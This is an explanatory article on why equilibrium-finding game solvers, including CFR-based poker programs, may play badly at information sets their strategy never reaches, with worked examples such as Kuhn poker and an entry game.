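# Poor play at unreachable information sets in equilibrium-finding game solvers

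## What does a game solver compute, and which situations does its strategy never reach?

A game solver is a program that computes how to play a game from the rules alone. The best-known solvers are for poker, where each player holds cards that the other cannot see, and some have beaten top professionals. Nearly all of these solvers look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, one per player, such that neither player could earn more by changing only their own strategy. This is a sensible target in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

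Nash equilibrium does not guarantee rational play in parts of a game that the players can reach only by making a mistake, as Farina and Sandholm point out in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (2021). A solver can therefore return a strategy that is an exact equilibrium but prescribes senseless moves in positions that an equilibrium opponent would never bring about. Human opponents and weaker programs do bring about such positions.

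### The game tree and what a player can see

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) uses Kuhn poker as its illustration, a game small enough to follow by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player passes or bets a second chip, and after a pass the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet either calls, by matching it, or folds and loses the chip already in. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

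A game tree shows everything that can happen in the game. The root is the deal, which game theorists treat as the move of a third player called chance. Each branching point below the root is a position where a player picks an action, and each leaf has a payoff.

The solver's side is the player who will use the strategy the program computes, and the opponent is the player it will face. If the solver's side moves first and holds the queen, the opponent has either the jack or the king. These are two different positions in the tree, but the solver's side cannot tell them apart, so it must act the same way in both. All the positions that the player to act cannot tell apart form an information set. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets.

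Solvers nearly always assume perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they saw or did. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) notes that without this assumption, the formal definition allows some odd games in which players must forget their own past decisions. With perfect recall, all the positions in one of a player's information sets share the same record of that player's own actions.

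A behaviour strategy gives a probability for every action available at each of a player's information sets, even those that the strategy's own choices elsewhere make impossible to reach.

Once both players and chance have their probabilities, any position has a reach probability, the probability that play arrives there. It is the product of all the action probabilities on the path from the root, and it splits into one factor from each player and one from chance:

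π(h) = π_solver(h) × π_opponent(h) × π_chance(h).

When the solver's side holds the queen, has passed, and now faces a bet, its information set contains two positions, one where the opponent holds the jack and one where the opponent holds the king. Suppose the solver's side always passes with a queen, and the opponent always bets a king and bluffs with a jack one time in three. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6, so the position with the jack has reach probability 1/6 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/18, and the position with the king has 1/6 × 1 × 1 = 1/6. The information set's reach probability is the sum of these, 2/9, and the position with the jack contributes a quarter of it.

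Whether to call or fold with the queen depends on that 1/4 probability. Calling wins two chips from a jack and loses two to a king, while folding loses one. If p is the probability of a jack, calling earns 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 on average, which beats −1 when p is above 1/4. At exactly 1/4 the two actions are equally good, because the opponent bluffs with one jack in three, the equilibrium frequency. If the opponent never bluffed, folding would be right, but if they bluffed with every jack, calling would be right and would raise the position's value to the solver's side from −1 to 0. The value of a position with hidden cards therefore depends on how the opponent plays on the way to it, unlike in chess, where the board shows everything that matters.

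### Value, equilibrium and exploitability

Write u(σ, τ) for the average payoff to the solver's side when it plays strategy σ and the opponent plays τ. This is a sum over the leaves of the tree, each payoff weighted by the leaf's reach probability. A solver looks for the σ that does best against the opponent's most damaging reply:

v = max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ).

The number v is the value of the game. Every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the players the same average payoffs, so there is only one such number however many equilibria exist. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of it:

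exploitability(σ) = v − min_τ u(σ, τ).

The exploitability of a strategy σ is the value of the game minus what σ earns against its worst-case opponent. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when σ is part of some Nash equilibrium (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026, *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*). In practice, solvers stop at an approximate equilibrium, called an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

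All of this is measured from the root of the game, so a payoff that sits behind a zero reach probability contributes nothing to u, whatever its size. *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* (Cao and Dang, 2025) restates a textbook theorem that identifies which information sets matter for equilibrium. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if, under some beliefs about which position in each information set the play has reached, each player does as well as possible from every information set that has positive reach probability. These beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The condition does not cover information sets with reach probability zero.

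### Two ways for an information set to go unreached

Perfect recall makes it easy to see how the zero can come about. A player's own factor is the same for every position in one of its information sets, so it comes out of the sum:

π(I) = π_own(I) × Σ π_others(h), summing over the positions h in I.

Chance deals every possible hand with positive probability, so if the product is zero, either the player's own earlier choice has ruled out the information set or the opponent never plays towards it (or both). The effect of bad play there depends a good deal on which of these is true.

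A poker program that always folds a seven and a two at its first decision never reaches the last betting round with that hand, whatever its opponent does. Its strategy still has entries for playing the hand there. Those entries do not affect its average payoff, so they are harmless as long as the program carries out its strategy without slips. Some solvers do not compute them. Instead of action probabilities, a common technique stores the product of a player's own probabilities along each sequence of its actions, then recovers the action probabilities by division. After an action the player never takes, this means dividing zero by zero. Kroer (2022), in *Lecture Note 6*, observes that the conversion is not unique there, so one can choose what to fill in.

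*Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1991) endorses the view that an equilibrium strategy describes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal. On this view, a strategy includes entries for playing on with a seven and a two because they help show why folding that hand is optimal.

Most of the trouble with solvers comes from information sets that the computed opponent avoids. A real opponent might reach one in the next hand, and the program will then play whatever its strategy happens to contain. The equilibrium condition restricts this part of the strategy only a little. Exploitability is defined against a worst-case opponent that can go anywhere, so the program must play well enough at these information sets that the opponent gains nothing by reaching them. Above that threshold, the condition doesn't distinguish excellent play from dreadful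 play.

### Two small games

The smallest example, from Farina and Sandholm, has three outcomes and no hidden information. The opponent moves first and can end the game at once, winning 1 from the solver's side. If it plays on, the solver's side chooses between an action that gives both players 0 and one that wins 5 from the opponent. The opponent should end the game, because even the 0 is worse for it than winning 1. The solver's side then never moves, so a strategy that would choose the 0 is still part of a Nash equilibrium. If the opponent mistakenly plays on, that strategy gets 0 when it could have won 5.

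Choosing 5 over 0 is easy, but the right choice takes some work to find when some information is hidden. A slightly larger game, the entry game, shows this. The opponent first chooses Out or In. Out gives both players 0. After In, the solver's side picks U or D while the opponent picks L or R, and neither sees the other's choice. The solver's side then receives the amount below, and the opponent loses the same amount.

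| Solver's side | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

In is always a mistake for the opponent. Every number in the table is at least 1, so the opponent loses at least 1 by entering, however the solver's side responds, and the value of the game is 0. Any play after In can belong to a Nash equilibrium as long as Out remains the opponent's best choice, which it always does here. Always playing U, always playing D and every mixture of the two therefore have an exploitability of zero.

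They are not equally good if the opponent does enter. Let the solver's side play U with probability p. Against L it earns 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and against R it earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the guaranteed amount, the smaller of the two, is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/4. The solver's side then earns 1.75 either way. An opponent who enters by mistake can limit its loss to 1.75 by playing L with probability 1/4, so no strategy guarantees more. Always playing U guarantees only 1, because the opponent can play R, and always playing D also guarantees only 1, because the opponent can play L.

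Both ways of going unreached occur in this game. The opponent's decision to stay out prevents the solver's side from choosing between U and D, and also prevents the opponent itself from choosing between L and R. An equilibrium therefore leaves the opponent's choice after In as unconstrained as the choice of the solver's side, so the computed opponent is not a reliable guide to what the solver's side should prepare for.

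An equilibrium strategy does not always have this much freedom at unreached information sets. When the solver plays second in Kuhn poker, there is an equilibrium in which the opponent, moving first, never bets, so the solver never reaches its three information sets for facing a bet. Its strategy there is still completely determined: it must call with the king, fold the jack, and call with the queen exactly one time in three. The opponent is so close to indifferent about betting that it could profit by bluffing with a jack if the solver called with the queen less often, or by betting a king if the solver called more often. In the entry game, going In loses at least 1 even against the worst reply, which leaves the solver room to play badly. Roughly speaking, an equilibrium strategy is free to respond badly to the mistakes that would lose anyway. The value lost through such responses has a definite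 bound.

### Weak and strong solutions

Board game researchers met a version of this problem long before anyone solved a poker game. In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) distinguishes three senses in which a game can be solved. A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value from the starting position is known. Hex is the usual example, because a short argument shows that the first player wins without giving a winning strategy. A game is weakly solved when a strategy is known that achieves at least that value from the start, for either player, with reasonable computing resources. It is strongly solved when such a strategy is known for every legal position.

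Tic-tac-toe, which is a draw with correct play, illustrates the difference between weak and strong solutions. A weak solution only has to guarantee a draw, and Allis notes that it need not win even when an opponent's mistake makes a win possible. A strong solution has to take advantage of every such mistake. Tic-tac-toe, nim and many chess endgames have strong solutions. So does hypergammon, a version of backgammon with three checkers a side, so games with dice can have them too.

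Hidden information makes a strong solution difficult to define, which is a deeper problem than the size of the computation. A strong solution is defined by the value of each position, but the value of holding a queen and facing a bet in Kuhn poker depends on how often the opponent bluffs. It could be −1, 0 or something else. Bowling and colleagues conclude that strong solutions are not well defined for games with hidden information. The entry game avoids this problem only because nothing is hidden when the opponent enters, so 1.75 is the uncontested right answer there. In poker, a player who wants to play well after an opponent makes a move that no equilibrium player would make must first decide what to believe about the opponent's cards.

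A weak solution remains possible, and Bowling and colleagues announced one in January 2015 for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of the game with fixed bet sizes. It is the smallest variant of poker that people play competitively, and it has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The paper's title uses the word "solved", but its text uses the more careful phrase "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" is Allis's term, and "essentially" means that the strategy is an approximation close enough to perfect to pass a specific test. The test supposes that someone plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years (about 61 million hands), using the most damaging counter-strategy without a mistake. If the strategy's exploitability is below about a thousandth of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand, the luck of the cards would prevent even this player from showing with 95% confidence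 that the strategy is imperfect. The computed strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, after 68.5 days of computation on a cluster of 200 machines.

The solution shows what nearly unreached information sets look like in a real game. Players have long argued over whether the dealer should ever "limp", or open by calling instead of raising. The computed dealer limps 0.06% of the time overall and no more than 0.5% of the time with any hand. It also almost never makes the last permitted raise of the first betting round. With a pair of aces it does so less than 0.01% of the time, although some strong human players make that raise with a wide range of hands. A human dealer can therefore repeatedly put the program in situations that the computed dealer hardly ever reaches. The solution's low exploitability guarantees that habitual limping wins next to nothing beyond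 the value of the game, but the program may still win less from a habitual limper than it should.

In an extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) matched their solution, Cepheus, against older programs spanning a decade. One was Polaris, which narrowly won a match against human professionals in 2008. Polaris would lose about 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a perfect counter-strategy, but it lost only about 22 to Cepheus. Only some of that gap, and perhaps very little, can come from poor play at unreached information sets. Winning the full 235 would require knowing Polaris's strategy and risking being exploited in order to attack it, and an equilibrium strategy does neither, however well it plays after mistakes. Cepheus won more against people, and even the top fifth of its regular visitors lost 87 thousandths per hand. These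 results suggest that a weak solution can win a good deal from opponents who make mistakes, though it isn't guaranteed to win as much as it could.

Limit hold'em was about the largest game anyone had solved in full by then. For larger games, solvers usually work on an abstraction, a smaller model of the game that treats similar situations as identical. Zinkevich and colleagues, for example, sorted the hands of limit hold'em into ten groups on each betting round, which cut the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ to 5.73 × 10⁷. A blueprint is a strategy for the whole game that a program computes in advance, often in such an abstraction. The program may play the blueprint unchanged or refine it during play.

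## What can bad play at an unreached information set cost?

In a zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against every opponent, however badly it plays after the opponent's mistakes. Bad play there can waste what the opponent has just given away, but no more than that. The proof takes one line. If σ* is an equilibrium strategy, then for any opponent strategy τ,

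u(σ*, τ) ≥ min_τ′ u(σ*, τ′) = v.

The inequality holds because the solver's side averages at least as much against τ as against the most damaging opponent strategy, and the equality holds because an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. The proof applies to any opponent strategy τ, so the solver's side averages at least v even if the opponent blunders on the first move and plays perfectly from then on.

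The entry game has a value of 0. If the opponent goes In by mistake, good play then guarantees the solver's side 1.75, an amount known in the literature as a gift. Always playing U guarantees only 1, so the solver's side may lose 0.75 of the gift, but it still gets more than the game's value.

Some equilibrium strategies give back the entire gain. Suppose the entry game has a third action, F, that gives the solver's side a payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does. Always playing F after In gives back the whole 1.75, but it is also part of an equilibrium because the opponent gains nothing by entering. If F's payoff were −0.5, the opponent would profit by going In, and always playing F would no longer be an equilibrium strategy.

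Researchers noticed this behaviour as soon as they had software that could solve fairly large games. *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) quotes a 1997 observation by Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who had built a solver called GALA. If a player is sure of winning $1 against a perfect opponent, and the opponent makes a mistake that would let the player win $10,000 at once, an equilibrium strategy may keep playing for the $1.

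A solver produced a similar result in Guess-the-Ace, a game that Miltersen and Sørensen describe in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*. A dealer shuffles a deck of 52 cards. The opponent can end the game with no money changing hands, or offer the guesser $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. The opponent should end the game, and either guess can be part of an exact equilibrium. When Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game with Gambit, a standard game theory program, the strategy it returned for the guesser was to say that the top card is the ace of spades. According to the lecture notes *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024), if the opponent does make the offer, the sensible guess is worth more than $980 on average and the one Gambit chose is worth less than $20.

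The guarantee covers the average over everything chance might deal, and the loss on a single hand can be much larger. Suppose the solver's side holds a strong or a weak card with equal probability, and the opponent, who can't see which, chooses between Out, which has a payoff of 0, and In. After In, the solver's side always wins 6 with the strong card, but with the weak card it can choose either to win 2 or to lose 6. Good play averages 4, so the opponent gives up 4 by going In. A strategy that chooses to lose 6 averages 0 after In, which still gives the opponent no reason to enter, so it is part of an exact equilibrium. With the weak card, though, this strategy does 8 worse than good play, which is twice what the opponent gives up by going In.

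### The case for leaving the fault alone

Against a perfect opponent, the fault doesn't lower the solver's payoff. Play never reaches the badly played information sets, or reaches them only when the opponent loses nothing by doing so, and the solver's side still gets the value of the game. Against a weaker opponent, it gets at least that much. Many people who build game-playing programs regard this as enough. Farina himself, before turning to the fault, notes that an equilibrium strategy is often the safe choice even against top poker professionals, because they quickly exploit weaknesses in a program that departs from equilibrium to attack their play.

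The record of play supports this view. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) point out in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* that Nash equilibrium was the target for Libratus and DeepStack, which beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, and for the winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition over many years. A more recent example is Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) explains that Obscuro deliberately does not model its opponent. It occasionally plays an opening that can lose in two moves, a needless risk against a weak player.

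This argument supports playing an equilibrium strategy, but it doesn't justify choosing a bad one. Modelling an opponent is risky because the model may be wrong. In the entry game, playing U with probability 1/4 instead of always playing it carries no risk, because both strategies have zero exploitability. The choice among equilibria also seems to matter in practice. Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, in *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, found a significant gap between the best and worst equilibrium strategies against imperfect opponents. Kubíček and colleagues show that poor play at unreached information sets can lower a program's expected payoff even against a rational opponent when the program re-solves part of a game during play.

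The argument also makes three assumptions, each of which can fail: the game is two-player and zero-sum, the strategy is an exact equilibrium of the real game, and the player carries it out without mistakes.

### Approximate equilibria and rare situations

Solvers usually stop at an ε-equilibrium. Conditional regret measures how badly such a strategy plays in a rare situation. For an information set I on the solver's side, the conditional regret r(I) is how much the player could gain by playing differently from I onward, given that play has reached I. The probability of reaching I under the computed strategies is p.

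Suppose the solver's side keeps its strategy everywhere else and switches to the best possible play from I onward. The switch matters only in the fraction p of games that reach I, so it raises the average payoff by p × r(I). No switch can gain more than ε, and therefore

p × r(I) ≤ ε, or r(I) ≤ ε/p.

Leduc poker, a small game researchers use for testing, illustrates the scale. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card, and a single shared card comes between the two rounds of betting. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) gives 23 chips as the largest regret that any play can cause at an information set in this game. With an ε of 0.01 chips, the bound is as follows.

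| Reach probability of the information set | Largest conditional regret allowed (chips) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 2,300 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

When the reach probability is 1 in 2,300 or lower, the bound doesn't rule out even the worst play possible under the rules. When the reach probability is zero, there is no bound, even if ε is also zero.

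In a large game, the bound rules nothing out at almost every information set. A player in heads-up limit hold'em can put at most 24 big blinds into a hand, so no change of play can gain more than 48. If ε is a thousandth of a big blind, roughly the precision of the 2015 solution by Bowling and colleagues, the bound exceeds 48 big blinds wherever the reach probability is under 1 in 48,000. The reach probabilities of all the information sets add up to the average number of decisions in a hand, which is less than 24. Therefore, at most about 1.2 million of the game's 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets can have a reach probability of at least 1 in 48,000. The solution may play very well at the rest, but this bound doesn't guarantee that it does.

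Low exploitability still limits how much an opponent can win from these situations. Exploitability is a worst case over all opponents, including one who heads for a particular information set whenever possible. If a strategy's exploitability is 0.01 chips, that opponent wins at most 0.01 chips per game beyond the game's value, however large the conditional regret is at that information set. A large regret can coexist with low exploitability if the opponent loses about as much getting there as they gain from the bad play, if the cards rarely allow the situation, or if the solver's side makes choices that avoid it.

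An approximate strategy therefore has a slightly lower worst-case payoff than an exact one, equal to the value of the game minus the strategy's exploitability. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, use this payoff as the baseline for methods that try to exploit an opponent's errors at limited risk. The usual baseline is the value of the game, but a strategy computed in an abstraction may not guarantee it.

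### Exploitability in the wrong game

A strategy's guaranteed minimum payoff is of little use if nobody knows what it is. In no-limit hold'em, players choose their own bet sizes, and the two-player game has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Lisy and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, note that computing the most damaging counter-strategy is infeasible at this size. They developed a substitute that takes far less computation, called Local Best Response, which finds some of what a worst-case opponent could win. It showed that programs built on abstractions were poor approximations of an equilibrium. The method gives a lower bound on exploitability, so it can reveal that a strategy is weak, but a strategy that does well against it may still be exploitable.

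A solver can often compute exploitability inside its abstraction, but the worst case then covers only opponents who stay within that abstraction. Suppose the full entry game gives the opponent a third action after In, X, which wins 3 against U and loses 2 against D. The value of the full game is still 0, because always playing D wins at least 1 from anyone who enters. In an abstraction that leaves out X, always playing U still has zero exploitability, but an opponent in the full game can go In, play X and win 3 every time.

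Here the bad play causes a net loss. Entering was a mistake in the abstraction, but it is the opponent's best move in the full game against this strategy, so the solver's side gains nothing from it to offset the bad play. Such losses can arise when the abstraction leaves out moves or groups hands together. An opponent who can tell apart two hands that the abstraction merges may be able to exploit how the program plays them.

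### When the player itself slips

The inequality at the start of this section gives a guarantee only for σ* as written. If the solver's side deviates from σ*, the guarantee no longer applies.

Bad play at an unreached information set can lower a player's average payoff even in a game where the opponent makes no decisions. Suppose the player can stop, for a payoff of 0, or continue and then choose between losing 1 and losing 100. The game's value is 0, so any strategy that stops is optimal whatever it would do after continuing, and a solver may return "stop, but if you continue, lose 100". If a software fault, or a person relaying the program's moves, turns "stop" into "continue" once in a thousand games, the player loses an average of 0.1 per game with this strategy, compared with 0.001 if the strategy chose to lose 1 after continuing.

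This danger is small when a program plays its own moves, and Farina and Sandholm rule it out by assuming that the machine never errs. It deserves more attention when people carry out a computed strategy. A program can also create the danger without making an error if it switches strategies in the middle of a game, because it may then be in a position that the new strategy would never have reached.

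### Threats outside zero-sum games

In games that aren't zero-sum, bad play at an unreached information set can change what happens at the reached ones. In a small example from Farina and Sandholm, the opponent moves first and can end the game, which gives the opponent 0 and the solver's side 2. Otherwise, the solver's side chooses between an action that gives both players −1 and one that gives both players 1.

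In one Nash equilibrium, the opponent ends the game because the solver's side would respond to playing on with the action that hurts both. This threat is non-credible because, if the opponent did play on, carrying it out would lower the solver's side's payoff by 2, from 1 to −1, and by then there would be nothing to gain. In the other, sensible outcome, the opponent plays on and both earn 1.

The solver's side gets 2 as long as the opponent believes the threat. Against an opponent who doesn't, the strategy gets −1, well below its equilibrium payoff. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy would guarantee at least that payoff against any opponent. A program computed for the player who moves first would settle for 0 on its first move when it could have had 1, because the bad entry in the other player's computed strategy is a threat that nobody would carry out.

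No action in a zero-sum game hurts both players. Any chip the solver's side loses goes to the opponent, so a self-damaging response can't deter the opponent from playing on.

### A measure that can see the fault

Exploitability doesn't measure bad play after an opponent's mistake because the worst-case opponent doesn't make the mistake. Solving to a higher precision doesn't help when exploitability is already zero, as in the entry game.

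Conditional regret removes the factor p that makes bad play at rarely reached information sets look minor. Kroer and colleagues compute it by assuming that play has reached the information set with probability one. They use Bayes' rule and the computed strategies to find the probability of each position in the set, then compare the strategy's payoff from there onward with that of the best possible play. The maximum conditional regret is the largest such regret at any information set. One badly played information set is enough to raise it, however rarely play reaches that set.

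It is important to measure regret at both players' information sets. Suppose the solver's side always plays U in the entry game, and the computed opponent would play L after In. U is the best reply to L, earning 4, so the solver's side has no regret. The opponent has a regret of 3, because R would have cut its loss from 4 to 1. If the computed opponent would play R instead, it has no regret, but the solver's side has a regret of 1, because D earns 2 against R and U earns only 1. If the opponent mixes L and R while the solver's side still always plays U, the larger of the two regrets is at least 3/7. Both regrets are zero only if the solver's side plays U with probability 1/4 and the opponent plays L with probability 1/4, which are the strategies that give the solver's side its 1.75.

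The measure has some weaknesses. If the computed opponent never plays towards an information set, every position in it has weight zero, so Bayes' rule can't assign probabilities to them. This hardly matters in Guess-the-Ace, because the opponent hasn't seen the top card, so making the offer reveals nothing and the chance of the ace stays at 1 in 52. If the opponent had peeked, the right guess would depend on why they made the offer knowing the card, and the measure would need an assumption about that. The measure also takes the computed opponent's later play as given, so it gives no credit for setting traps that a real opponent might fall into. And because it is a maximum, a single blunder in a situation that arises once in a billion games counts as much as one in a situation that arises often.

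Even so, this measure can distinguish between strategies with the same exploitability. Farina and colleagues, who also use it, point out that it need not go to zero as strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. In their Leduc experiments, it stayed high for standard solvers.

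## Why does counterfactual regret minimization leave these situations badly played?

Most strong poker programs get their strategies from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. CFR learns how to play an information set only while the opponent it trains against still makes the moves that lead there. Once the opponent stops making those moves, which can happen after a single iteration, learning stops at that information set and the final strategy keeps whatever CFR had found by then.

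### Regret at a single decision

An action's regret is how much more a player would have won by always choosing that action. Suppose a player has faced the same decision many times and won 10 chips in total. Always raising would have won 16, always calling 12 and always folding 4, so the regrets are +6, +2 and −6. Regret matching chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so the player would next raise with probability 3/4, call with probability 1/4 and never fold. If no action has a positive regret, regret matching usually gives them all the same probability.

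This simple rule limits how large regrets can grow. *Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) states that if the payoffs of two actions never differ by more than L in one round, then after T rounds with |A| actions, no regret exceeds L√(|A|T). The bound holds even if an adversary who knows the player's probabilities sets the payoffs. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the regret per round goes to zero.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's regret per round is at most ε, the players' average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. Low regret means that no fixed strategy would have done much better against the opponent's past play, and a fixed strategy's average expected value against those past strategies equals its expected value against their average.

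CFR keeps separate regrets at every information set to avoid having to keep one for each complete strategy for the game. A player with only 30 two-way decisions has about a billion complete strategies.

### One iteration of CFR

All regrets start at zero, so both players begin by choosing uniformly at random. In each iteration, CFR works out how well each action would have done against the other player's current strategy. For a player's information set I and action a, the counterfactual value is

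v(I, a) = Σ π_others(h) × u(h, a), summing over the positions h in I.

Here u(h, a) is the player's average payoff if it takes action a at position h and both players follow their current strategies from then on. The weight π_others(h) is the product of the opponent's and chance's factors in the reach probability of h. The value is called "counterfactual" because this weight leaves out the player's own factor, as if the player had always chosen the actions that lead to I. If the weight included that factor, the player would stop learning about any line of play it had given up, and could never discover that the line had become good.

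The regret for an action in one iteration is its counterfactual value minus the value of the player's current mixture of actions:

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − Σ σ(I, b) × v(I, b), summing over the actions b.

CFR adds this to the running total R(I, a) from earlier iterations, and regret matching turns the totals into the strategy for the next iteration.

The current strategies may never settle down, so CFR normally returns an average of them:

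σ̄(I, a) = Σ π_own(I) × σ(I, a) / Σ π_own(I), with both sums over the iterations.

The formula weights each past strategy by the player's own factor. It describes a player who picks one of these strategies at random before the game and sticks to it. If that player reaches I, it is probably following a strategy that often leads there, so such strategies should count for more.

Either weight can fall to zero. If the opponent's factor is zero, every regret at I is zero for that iteration, so the current strategy at I does not change. If the player's own factor is zero, the regrets at I continue to change but the average strategy there does not.

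### What the convergence theorem leaves out

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets at the individual information sets. Together with the bound for regret matching, this limits the player's regret per iteration to

Δ × N × √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the range of the game's payoffs, N is the number of the player's information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. The average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium as T grows.

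Every regret in this theorem includes the weight π_others, so a large error in a situation that the opponent avoids adds little or nothing to the total. To see how good the play is once the situation arises, the weight has to come out again. Let W(I) be the sum of π_others(I) over all the iterations so far. This is how often play would have arrived at I, on average, if the player had always steered towards it. A finer version of the bound in Burch's thesis lets the range of payoffs vary from round to round, and it implies that

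R(I, a) / W(I) ≤ Δ × √(|A| / W(I)).

The left side is the regret per arrival for changing the action at I. The right side goes to zero only if W(I) grows without limit.

In Leduc poker, where payoffs run from −13 to +13 chips and a player has at most three actions, the bound falls to 0.1 chips once W(I) reaches about 203,000. If the opponent and chance produce the situation once in a thousand games, this takes about 203 million iterations, though CFR usually does much better than its worst-case bounds. If the opponent stops playing into the situation when W(I) has reached 10, the bound stays at 14.2 chips for the rest of the run.

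### The entry game by hand

In the entry game, the opponent can stay Out for a payoff of 0 or go In. If the opponent goes In, the solver's side picks U or D while the opponent picks L or R. Both players start by playing each action with probability 1/2, and in this run they update their regrets simultaneously.

U earns the solver's side 2.5 on average against an even mixture of L and R, and D earns 1.5. The opponent goes In half the time, so the counterfactual values are 1.25 for U and 0.75 for D. The current mixture of U and D has a counterfactual value of 1, so the regrets are +0.25 for U and −0.25 for D.

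For the opponent, L loses 2.5 on average and R loses 1.5. The mixture loses 2, so the regrets are −0.5 for L and +0.5 for R. This calculation doesn't use the opponent's own probability of going In. At the opponent's first decision, Out is worth 0, In is worth −2 and the mixture is worth −1, so the regrets are +1 for Out and −1 for In.

Regret matching now puts all the probability on the actions with positive regret. In iteration 2, the solver's side always plays U, and the opponent always stays Out and would play R after In. The running totals change as follows.

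| Action | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 | After iteration 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's side: U | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Solver's side: D | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Opponent: Out | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Opponent: In | −1 | −2 | −100 |
| Opponent: L | −0.5 | −3.5 | −297.5 |
| Opponent: R | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The solver's regrets for U and D stop changing after iteration 1, because the opponent has stopped going In and every later regret is weighted by zero. The solver's average strategy after T iterations plays U with probability 1 − 1/(2T), which is 0.995 after 100 iterations. At that point, an opponent who goes In and plays R loses only 1.005, whereas good play would have won 1.75. The opponent's loss approaches 1 as the run continues.

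In the limit, the solver's side always plays U and the opponent always stays Out. This is still a Nash equilibrium, because the opponent would still lose by entering and the solver's side gets 0 regardless of how it would play after In. After 100 iterations, the only appreciable error is that the opponent's average strategy still enters once in 200 games. This is left over from the first iteration and lowers the opponent's payoff by about 0.0125 per game.

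At the opponent's choice between L and R, CFR immediately finds that R is the better reply to U, and the total regret for L falls by 3 in every later iteration. But the average strategy stays at 50/50, because the opponent's own probability of reaching this choice is zero from iteration 2 onward, so only iteration 1 counts in the average. Against U, this mixture loses 2.5, while R would lose 1. The maximum conditional regret of the two average strategies therefore approaches 1.5, and running CFR for longer does not reduce it.

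The frozen average can also make the solver's own side play badly after an accidental move. For example, suppose a player can stop for 0, or continue and then choose between losing 1 and losing 100. After one iteration, CFR's current strategy is to stop, and to lose 1 if play continues anyway. But CFR returns the average strategy, which stays at 50/50 at the later choice, so a player who continues by accident loses 50.5 on average.

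### When the opponent comes back

Learning can resume if the frozen play is bad enough to attract the opponent. Suppose Out gave the solver's side 1.6 instead of 0, so that against the best play the opponent would lose only 0.15 more by entering than by staying Out. After iteration 1, the solver's side again plays U, and the opponent again plays Out and R. But against U, the opponent loses only 1 by going In and playing R, compared with 1.6 by staying Out. The total regret for In therefore rises from −0.2 to +0.4 in iteration 2. In iteration 3 the opponent enters with probability 2/3, so the solver's side can learn from its mistake.

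This feedback makes CFR converge to an equilibrium. In the modified game, the opponent gains by entering unless the solver's side plays U with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, so the average strategy must end up in or very near that range. The original game lacks this feedback because the opponent loses at least 1 by entering, whatever the reply. The opponent therefore stops entering for good, and the average strategy can keep any probability of U.

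Gibson's *Regret Minimization in Games and the Development of Champion Multiplayer Computer Poker-Playing* (2014) faces the same limit in its proof of which bad actions CFR eliminates. The proof covers strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, such as calling a bet with the jack in Kuhn poker. It requires the opponent to reach the information set with at least some fixed probability in at least some fixed share of the iterations. Gibson explains that this condition seems necessary because CFR stops adjusting its strategy at information sets the opponent doesn't reach, and it may need several iterations to drop a bad action.

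Regret matching can get stuck in this way even in a game with one simultaneous move. Gibson gives an example, which isn't zero-sum, where one of a player's actions is never worse than another and is strictly better against one of the opponent's two actions. After the first iteration, the player chooses the better action with probability 4/5 and the weaker one with probability 1/5. The opponent stops playing the only action against which the two have different payoffs, so the player continues to choose the weaker one with probability 1/5 for ever.

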